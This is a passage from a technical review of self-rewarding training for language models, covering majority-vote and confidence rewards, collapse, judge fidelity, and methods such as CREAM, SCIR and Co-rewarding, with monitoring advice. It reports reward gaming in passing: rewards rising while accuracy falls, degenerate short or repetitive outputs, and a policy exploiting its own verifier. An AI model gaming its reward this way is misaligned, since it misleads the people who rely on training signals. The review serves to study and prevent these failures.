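Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% reaches 80.3% after one ideal round and 91.7% after two. This increase doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If the model is asked for 17 × 24 and its 60% answer is 408, which is correct, it becomes more accurate. But if its 60% answer is 398 and 408 starts at 30%, the probability of 408 falls to 14.8% after one round and 6.2% after two.

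In practice, each round makes a small update that moves the model only part of the way to this optimum. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update covers at least some fixed share of the distance to that round's optimum. The condition in the main text is only that the probability rises each round, which would not be enough, because the increases could shrink and the probability could level off at, for example, 70%. In the limit, the model writes only responses with the original majority answer, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

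Once the remaining probability, $1-p$, is small, each update multiplies it by a roughly constant factor. If every update reaches its optimum, that factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 at $\beta = 1$. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance to its optimum, the factor is about 0.94.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, separately on each of four math problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed. On one problem, its share of the samples rose from 12.7% to 99.8% in 50 steps. With the eight samples per vote they used elsewhere, an answer with a 12.7% share would often lose the vote by chance, so the assumption that the majority answer stays the same is less safe in ordinary training.

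The paper concludes that all rewards based on votes or confidence sharpen the model's initial distribution, but it fully proves this only for votes. It sketches a proof for scores that rise with the probability of a response and leaves self-certainty to a separate analysis.

### Early gains, then decline

He and colleagues then trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes as the reward and once with the correct answers. At first the vote-trained model matched the other on three competition benchmarks and was sometimes ahead. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because its samples increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Changing the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples or the penalty for diverging from the reference model mostly just changed when the decline began. With the most stable combination of settings,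 the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Five different rewards failed in three ways:

| Reward | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline | Only the final answer counts, so unusual wording earns nothing |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline | The push towards probable tokens is less direct |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers | Every extra token lowers the product |
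| Average log-probability per token | Repetition | Repeated text is predictable and raises the average |
| Negative entropy | Repetition | The model is nearly certain of each repeated token |

These patterns also depend on the model and the task. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on code, negative entropy made responses much shorter.

Runs on single problems show the sharpening more clearly. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, with the average log-probability per token as the reward. The correctness of the greedy answer changed in only three runs, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model grew more confident in the answer it already preferred. In the two runs that changed from wrong to right, the highest-scoring sample had usually been correct all along, even while greedy decoding gave a wrong answer.

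Training on one problem can also change the answer to another. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems still went from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems that the model had learned to answer correctly when it trained on them directly. It already leaned towards the right answer on both, so a general increase in confidence may have been enough to correct its answers. The result therefore does not suggest that a model can learn correct mathematics from wrong labels.

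How long a model can train on its own scores before collapsing depends heavily on its abilities beforehand. Under majority-vote training, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while more than 80% of the rewards were still correct at the end of training for a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also finds that a model's existing grasp of logic determines whether this kind of training is stable and how it fails.

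He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a quick test of a starting model. They count the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards are right. The seven models tested lasted from 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer also gained more from training on correct answers. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training needed. It needs correct answers to check whether the rewards are right, although the paper presents it as requiring none.

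### Why the number of problems matters

The theorem alone does not predict a fall in accuracy. If every problem kept its original majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the accuracy of those answers, which is usually higher than that of a single response. For almost all rewards to become wrong, the model must have lost correct majorities it had at the start. The theorem treats each problem separately, so it cannot explain how training on some problems changes the majority on others.

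He and colleagues found that training collapsed only on larger sets of problems. They trained the model on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. Training did not collapse even on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong, and accuracy on two competition benchmarks improved although the votes were almost never right. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model had diverged about half as much from the starting model as it had after training on 512.

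Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a more precise explanation, using a model trained on $N$ yes-or-no problems, with "yes" as the majority answer to half of them. Some of the model's parameters matter to only one problem, and each of these receives $1/N$ of the training signal. Others affect every answer, for example by controlling a general tendency to say "yes", and receive signal from all the problems. With more problems, the model settles on an answer to each one more slowly, but the shared tendency grows as fast as before. A small chance surplus of "yes" can then tip undecided problems towards "yes", which increases the surplus, until the model says "yes" to everything. With few problems, the model becomes confident in its answer to each one before this can happen.

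In Ding's mathematical model, collapse begins at roughly

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\, G}$$

problems. Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less sure of its answers. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. Simulations confirmed the formula closely. In one set of them the threshold was 536 problems, but its closeness to the 512 in He and colleagues' experiment means little, because Ding chose the value of $\lambda$.

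Ding also trained a small neural network to decide which of two groups of digits had the larger sum, using majority votes as the reward. A version designed so that no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed. When Ding added such a parameter back, collapse returned and became more common as the parameter's influence grew. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in a small network. Predicting which networks would collapse was harder. In one setting where the theory predicted no risk of collapse, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

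Rewarding the network for keeping its "yes" and "no" answers balanced did not preserve its accuracy either. The answers stayed balanced but began to follow another shared pattern unrelated to the sums.

No one has yet measured these shared directions in a language model, where they might be a tendency to answer with a particular number or to keep answers short. However, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) shows that wrong majorities contribute to the collapse of language models, since obtaining the true labels for examples where the majority was wrong substantially reduced the collapse.

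### When the model can check its own answer

He et al. contrast votes and confidence with self-verification. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, finding 25 + 3 × 7 takes some searching, but checking it takes one multiplication and one addition. The model wrote a solution and then, given a judge prompt, said whether the solution was correct.

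Two Qwen3 base models improved more with this reward than with the average log-probability. Midway through training, the reward became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the verifier, but it then recovered and stayed right more than half the time. Meanwhile, the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. It also worked with two judge prompts, while the base model worked with only one.

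The paper classifies self-verification as an external reward because the rules of arithmetic don't depend on the model. But the model applies those rules itself, and can apply them wrongly, so this is still self-scoring. It differs from voting because checking a sum requires a computation the model can do reliably, while a vote only repeats the model's preferences. This fits the Sudoku results, where only the largest model could use the rules well enough to benefit. One arithmetic puzzle is not enough to show that self-verification avoids collapse in general.

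He and colleagues exclude general self-rewarding methods, in which a model grades essays or advice, so applying their conclusions to those methods is an inference. Part of their argument still applies. If a judge's grades stay fixed, repeated training moves probability towards the response the judge grades highest, even if it is wrong. But a judge can give its best grade to a response the policy rarely writes, whereas a vote always rewards the most common answer. Judge-based training therefore need not reinforce the responses the policy already tends to write, although its gains also tend to fade after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues note that judge prompts fit their definition of sharpening, but they did not test any.

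### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the starting model. They prove that its influence fades exponentially over repeated rounds and describe this as a safeguard against collapse. However, the reward they analyse is the current policy's log-probability, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, not a written grade.

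Their measure of failure is how often the model gives its own favourite response, $y_t^*$, a low probability. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$P\big(\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big) \lesssim \frac{B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad B_T = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The term $\kappa_0$ represents the starting model's effect and is the average of 1 divided by the probability that model gives its favourite response. If every favourite starts with a probability of 1%, $\kappa_0$ is 100. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability of a favourite on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and the runner-up.

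This bound does not depend on whether the model's answers are correct. In the example about the sky, the probability of the sea answer rose from 48% to 62% and then to 81% when the model trained on its own log-probabilities. Under the threshold of one half that Fu and colleagues use for a single round, the model fails at the start and succeeds after one round, even though it is now more likely to give the wrong answer. By contrast, He and colleagues measure accuracy, so they would count the same change as a loss. The two results are compatible because a model can become confident from almost any starting point, but the starting point determines what it becomes confident in.

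Even as a statement about confidence, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With $n$ = 10,000, $c$ = 0.01 and $\kappa_0$ = 100, $B_T$ is 10 + 10 = 20 after one round, 10 + 3.0 = 13.0 after two and 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 after three. The second term shrinks exponentially, but the first stays at 10. The starting model limits how small the first term can be, although Fu and colleagues describe that term as independent of it. Since $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, $1/\sqrt c$ is at least $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$. With $n$, $c$ and $\gamma$ fixed, rounds after the first can therefore lower the bound by at most half, and a starting model that is very unsure on even one prompt keeps the bound high however many rounds follow.

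## Repeating the cycle without collapse

In a second round of self-scored training, the policy writes different responses than it did in the first, and nobody has checked how well it scores them. The same network writes and grades the responses, so every update meant to improve its answers also changes how it grades them.

The responses to each prompt also become more alike. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected responses from four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between the scores shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. The DPO gradient depends on the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, so it goes to zero as the responses converge. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that training then collapses. But common optimisers scale small gradients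 back up, so the policy probably keeps changing, using pairs whose labels are increasingly arbitrary.

### When the judge changes with the policy

Bad labels and a changing judge can both ruin a run. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, separate the two. They measure the quality of self-scores with self-reward fidelity (SRF):

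$$\mathrm{SRF} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\,1-|o(x,y)-r(x,y)|\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is the oracle's score for a response and $r$ is the model's own, both between 0 and 1. With yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of responses on which the two agree. The responses must come from the current policy.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered each question from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, five times. It labelled its own answers safe or unsafe and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO for three rounds. With GPT-5 as the oracle, answer quality (the share of answers GPT-5 accepted) rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and fidelity rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. When Zhu and colleagues corrected some of the model's wrong labels, answer quality reached 95.6%.

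They then flipped some of the correct labels in the first round only and continued each run in two ways. In one, the judge kept changing with the policy. In the other, a frozen copy of the starting model did all the later judging while the policy kept learning and writing new answers. The table gives changes in answer quality in percentage points. The first-round figures are the totals minus the later changes.

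| First-round labels that match the oracle | Round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3, changing judge | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

When 72.1% of the labels were correct, training on the incorrect ones lowered the score by only half a point. Nearly all the damage came later, and only when the judge could change. When 76.3% were correct, answer quality rose in the first round before it fell, so anyone checking only the answers would have missed the problem at first.

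The last row has the most dramatic result, a final answer quality of 11.6%, but it is less relevant to ordinary self-scoring. Zhu and colleagues had flipped 80% of the correct labels, which left 83% of all labels wrong, so the model was in effect trained on reversed preferences.

Their explanation is that the model uses the same parameters to answer and to judge. A small update that improves the answers also improves the judging if both improvements lie in roughly the same direction. But if wrong labels turn the update against the direction that improves judging, the model becomes a worse judge before it labels the next round. They prove this for a single step and leave the full training run to future work.

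The fidelity at which gain turns to loss depends on the model and the task. For Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions, it lay between 76.3% and 80.6%. Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8%, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% when it trained on its own unaltered labels. It improved consistently only when Zhu and colleagues corrected at least 30% of its wrong labels, which raised its starting fidelity to about 80%. Yet Qwen3-4B improved on ARC's science questions from a starting fidelity of 78.5%.

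A threshold doesn't carry over partly because fidelity depends on how good the answers are. If 89.9% of answers are good, a judge that approves everything has a fidelity of 89.9%, which is higher than the 84.8% Llama-3.1-8B's judge had at the start. Several final results are close to what such a judge would get. Fidelity ended about one point below answer quality both in the successful run (91.1% and 92.2%) and when Llama-3.2-3B failed (44.4% and 45.4%). On ARC, where Qwen3-4B answered only 32.2% of questions correctly, approving everything would give a fidelity of 32.2%, so the judge's 78.5% shows that it can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

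Zhu and colleagues also noticed the two figures converging in failing runs, and suggested that the judge could no longer tell good answers from bad ones. It is safer to report the judge's approval rates for good and bad answers separately, because a judge that approves everything is then easy to spot.

They also show that altering nothing but the training prompts can make an otherwise stable run fail.

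### Protecting the judge

The simplest remedy is to freeze the judge, and on unaltered data this costs little. After three rounds, Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.5% with a frozen judge and 92.2% with a changing one. But a frozen judge can't benefit from anything the model learns, so Zhu and colleagues propose limiting the updates instead. Their Projection Decoupling Defense works as follows:

1. Choose 16 questions and answers as fixed probes.
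2. At the start of each round, compute how the parameters affect the verdict on each probe, using the gradient of log P(SAFE) − log P(UNSAFE).
3. At every training step, find the part of the planned update $\Delta$ that lies in the directions of these gradients, and halve it.

In symbols, with the columns of $Q$ as perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions and $\alpha = 0.5$,

$$\Delta' = \Delta - \alpha\, QQ^{\top}\Delta$$

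To a first approximation, the verdict scores on the probes then change half as much as they otherwise would.

With this defence, Llama-3.2-3B ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, though still below where it started. Three stronger models lost only 0.2 to 0.3 points compared with ordinary training. In the runs with altered prompts, final answer quality was 2.9 to 34.5 points higher than without the defence. Halving the update in random directions helped less than halving it in the probe directions (79.9% against 85.2% for Llama-3.1-8B in one such test).

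The frozen judge scored even higher in that test, at 87.7%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the defence scored higher, at 81.7% against the frozen judge's 79.4%. These are single runs, so it's unclear which is better. The defence adds about 2.4% to training time and uses an extra 4 GB of GPU memory and 13 GB of system memory. It also blocks some good changes. In clean training, 45% of what it removed would have improved the judge, 40% would have harmed it, and the rest was too uncertain to classify.

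For Llama-3.1-8B, a changing judge gained 0.7 points when the labels were good but lost almost 13 when 28% of them were wrong. Freezing the judge therefore seems the better default unless there is evidence that the judge is improving.

### Agreement between rounds

*CREAM* (Wang, He et al., 2024) lets the judge change but relies on it less when it disagrees with the previous one. Each response's score is its implicit reward relative to the original model. In each round, the current and previous models both rank five responses to every prompt. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs they order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Five responses make ten pairs, so if the models disagree on two, $\tau$ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

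CREAM rescales this to a number between 0 and 1 and averages it over all prompts:

$$C = \mathrm{mean}\left(\frac{\tau+1}{2}\right)$$

It then uses $C$ as the soft label for every pair. If $\tau$ is 0.6 on average, training treats each chosen response as having an 80% chance of being better. The table shows Llama-3's average accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, with the implicit reward as the score in both rows:

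| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

Plain self-rewarding ended almost 12 points below where it started, while CREAM fell less than one point from its peak. CREAM needs only one more stored checkpoint and one more pass over each response.

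The stated reason for CREAM is that two models will often rank a pair of responses inconsistently if the responses are about equally good, and training shouldn't force a choice between them. But $C$ is an average over all prompts, so every pair in a round gets the same soft label, whether the responses are close or clearly different in quality. Simpler ways to restrain training also helped a little. After two rounds, multiplying the DPO loss by 0.25 gave an average of 81.32, and adding a penalty on how far the policy moves gave 81.81.

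The paper gives the first value of $C$ as 0.39 in one place and 0.73 in another, for what appears to be the same comparison. A soft label of 0.39 would mean that the rejected response is probably the better one. Later values ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, so agreement remained high even as accuracy began to fall.

Agreement also couldn't make up for a model's poor judgement. Llama 2 7B, a weaker model, fell from 49.35 to 40.08 in two rounds of plain self-rewarding. CREAM prevented this drop but raised the model to only 50.51. The same model reached 59.35 when its responses were scored by an outside reward model, helped by the benchmarks' own training labels.

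### Agreement between the written judge and the implicit reward

A model trained with DPO can score a response both by writing a grade and by its implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that, for a Mistral-7B model trained by self-rewarding, the two methods disagreed on about half of all response pairs, which is the rate expected by chance. The written grades identified the better response only about 50% of the time on RewardBench, so they were probably close to random guesses.

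Their method, SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards), trains the two scorers to agree:

1. A judge prompt asks which of two responses is better, in two wordings and both orders. The average of the four probabilities is the written judge's estimate.
2. The implicit rewards give a second estimate, $\sigma(m)$.
3. If one estimate is more than 70% confident, it becomes a constant target for the other, and an extra term pushes the other to be confident too.
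4. DPO trains only on pairs where both scorers prefer the same response.

The labels come from the current model at every training step, so the judge changes within a round as well as between rounds. These are Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Source of the labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written grades | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
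| Implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% |
| Outside reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% |
| SCIR | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% |

SCIR's lead is large, but it is less clear how much of it comes from agreement. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round, they reached 22.69% without the consistency loss and 22.43% without the rule in step 4, so removing either part left most of that round's gain. SCIR also differed from the self-scoring baselines in other ways, including several judge prompts and a length penalty.

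The evidence for the filter itself is better. On RewardBench, labels on which the two scorers agreed were more accurate than labels from either scorer alone. However, the filter requires four judge calls per pair at every training step and discards every pair on which the scorers disagree.

### Other wordings and a slower teacher

Majority voting has the same problem, since a model can raise its reward just by agreeing with itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this a "self-consistent illusion" in *Co-rewarding* and try to prevent it by taking the votes from another source.

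One version rephrases every question. The majority answer to the rephrased question becomes the label for the original, and the other way round. If a model answers 398 to "17 × 24" but 408 when asked how many eggs are in 24 boxes of 17, training no longer simply reinforces each answer. The other version takes the votes from a teacher that slowly follows the policy:

$$\text{teacher} \leftarrow \alpha\cdot\text{teacher} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{policy}$$

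This averages the parameters of the two models. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the original teacher would still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues raise $\alpha$ during training until the teacher barely changes, so by the end it works much like a frozen judge. A third version combines the rephrasing and the teacher.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the MATH problems without answers and compared the results with ordinary votes and with correct answers as the reward:

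| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 | 31.2 |
| Ordinary votes | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 | 58.6 |
| Votes on rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 | 60.3 |
| Votes from slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 | 60.3 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 | 59.9 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 | 60.3 |

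On average, two of the versions match training on correct answers, but only because of GSM8K, where the model started at an implausibly low 27.8% and probably had to learn the answer format. Training on correct answers was better on the other three benchmarks, and all three versions scored below ordinary votes on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also report that their training stayed stable where other self-scored rewards collapsed, which matters more for repeated training.

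The rephrased version needs a second set of questions and a second set of samples. The slow teacher also needs its own samples, but it needs no extra network because it replaces the reference model that GRPO already uses. GRPO's penalty then measures how far the policy has moved from the teacher, which itself slowly follows the policy.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

All of these methods rely on mistakes showing up as disagreements. Suppose two scorers are each right on 70% of pairs and make their mistakes independently. They agree on the right label in 49% of pairs and on the wrong one in 9%. Keeping only the pairs they agree on raises label accuracy from 70% to 84% (49/58).

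Now suppose the scorers share a mistaken belief that gives both of them the wrong label on 20% of pairs. On the remaining 80%, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the other. Each is still right on 70% of pairs overall, but the filter works much less well:

| Mistakes | Pairs on which the scorers agree | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 84% |
| Partly shared | 82.5% | 74% |
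| Always the same | 100% | 70% |

Agreement between scorers becomes less informative as it rises. Two independent scorers that were each right 90% of the time would agree on about 82% of pairs, so the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell two good scorers from two mediocre ones that make the same mistakes.

Scorers within one model can easily make the same mistakes, because they learned from the same text and use the same parameters. A mistaken belief such as the story about the sea will probably affect the written grade, the implicit reward, last round's model, the slow teacher and the answers to a rephrased question. Training the scorers to agree makes agreement an even worse test of correctness, because the loss also falls when one scorer's output shifts to match the other's mistake.

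### Chosen and rejected responses from different models

Temporal Self-Rewarding leaves the judge alone and tries to restore the contrast between the two responses. Each round has these steps:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model grades all 14.
2. The best response from the current model becomes the chosen one. The worst of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
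3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more responses. If the current model grades the best of them above the chosen response, it takes that response's place.
5. The current model trains on the updated pairs, and the method discards the future model.

Llama-3.1-8B started with a length-controlled win rate of 8.73%. It reached 27.94% after two rounds of the new method, compared with 19.92% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Each round of the new method includes two training runs, so both totals cover four runs, but the new method uses more samples. At seven responses per model, its two rounds take 42 responses per prompt, while four ordinary rounds take 28.

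Most of the benefit came from the old rejected responses. Four rounds without the future model reached 25.73%. Across five models, the advantage over ordinary self-rewarding ranged from 0.04 points for Llama-3.2-3B (3.41% against 3.37%) to 12.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

A wider contrast between responses can reflect length rather than quality. The initial model's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 1,324 characters and the final model's 2,063, so some pairs may mainly teach the policy to write longer answers. If the judge prefers a wrong answer, a wider contrast doesn't correct the mistake and makes it easier for the policy to learn. According to the paper, the method also depends on ordinary self-rewarding producing at least some improvement.

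The judge did limit the results. Both the ordinary and the temporal method improved significantly when an outside judge with 13 billion parameters graded the responses. A 6-billion-parameter version of the same judge did about as well as the model judging itself.

### Outside anchors

An outside anchor is any source of judgement that training on self-scores can't change, such as a program that checks answers, a set of human labels or a separate model. It can catch errors that every scorer inside the policy misses, unless it has the same blind spot.

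An outside judge isn't necessarily better than the model's own scoring. SCIR beat an outside reward model by nine points, and with Llama-3, CREAM scored slightly higher after two rounds than training on outside scores did (83.37 against 82.12). Zhou and colleagues suggest that their reward model did less well because it had learned from other models' responses. Checkable tasks avoid this problem, because a program that compares an answer with the correct one works equally well whichever model wrote it.

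Anchors can be part of training. Kimi K2 keeps training its critic on problems with checkable answers, and DICE mixes earlier preference pairs into every round. Anchors can also be held out and used only to measure training. Both uses are worthwhile, but they need separate data, because a judge will be more accurate on the labels it was trained on than on others.

The main weakness of checkable tasks is their narrow coverage. A judge can become more reliable on arithmetic without becoming more reliable on medical advice. Results from Zhu and colleagues give some reason for caution, although they concern the defence, not anchors. In runs with altered prompts, probes drawn from safety questions raised answer quality by 10.7 points on safety, but by only 2.8 and 3.2 points on two sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. An anchor should therefore include the kinds of task that self-scores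 will label, even if this means paying people to judge a few hundred essays.

### What to monitor, and when to stop

Monitoring starts before the first round. Save the starting checkpoint, set aside prompts that training will never use, and store a few hundred of the starting model's responses along with its verdicts on them. Then log the following after every round:

| Quantity | Sign of trouble |
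|---|---|
| Oracle's rating of new answers to the held-out prompts | Falls in two successive rounds |
| Judge's approval of good answers and of bad answers, according to the oracle | The two rates move closer together |
| New judge's verdicts on the stored responses | Many verdicts change, mostly in one direction |
| Average self-score | Rises while the oracle's rating doesn't |
| Gap between chosen and rejected responses, rated by a fixed outside scorer | Shrinks towards zero |
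| Difference in length between chosen and rejected responses | Grows from round to round |
| Agreement between scorers or rounds | Rises while accuracy against the oracle doesn't |
| Questions with at least one correct answer in many attempts | Falls while single-answer accuracy rises |

The last pattern is typical of sharpening, and may be acceptable if only single answers matter. The stored responses are especially useful because they stay the same, so any change in their grades must come from the judge or from randomness in its verdicts. Comparing their old and new grades needs no new labels, and would quickly show a drift towards high grades like the one in Meta-Rewarding.

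The judge deserves attention before the answers do, since answer quality can still rise for a round after the labels have gone bad.

A few dozen labels can detect a collapse in the judge's fidelity, but detecting the start of one takes hundreds. Zhu and colleagues estimated fidelity from small samples in a run where it was 91.1%, and found a standard deviation of 3.0 points with 32 labels and 1.1 points with 256. Simple random sampling would give 5.0 and 1.8 points, so it would be unwise to rely on their lower figures. In their main experiment, a drop in fidelity from 80.6% to 76.3% separated a small overall gain from a loss of six points. Detecting a drop of that size at the usual 5% significance level takes about 700 labels per round, and even then the test would miss it half the time.

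If the judge gets worse while the answers are still improving, the response that takes the least work is to go back to the last good judge, freeze it and let the policy continue training. If the answers get worse, training should stop and return to the best checkpoint. In the CREAM experiment, plain self-rewarding peaked at 80.99 after one round, then fell in each of the next two. Stopping after those two falls and returning to the best checkpoint would have wasted two rounds but kept the model that scored 80.99 instead of one that scored 68.59. Stopping also makes sense when a round's gain is smaller than the margin of error, since later rounds usually add less and the risk of drift remains.

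New outside labels are worth collecting when the judge's approval rates for good and bad answers converge, or when a frozen judge no longer separates the policy's responses. A good share of them should go to a random sample of the pairs on which every scorer confidently agrees, not just to pairs where the scorers disagree and the labels are most obviously in doubt.
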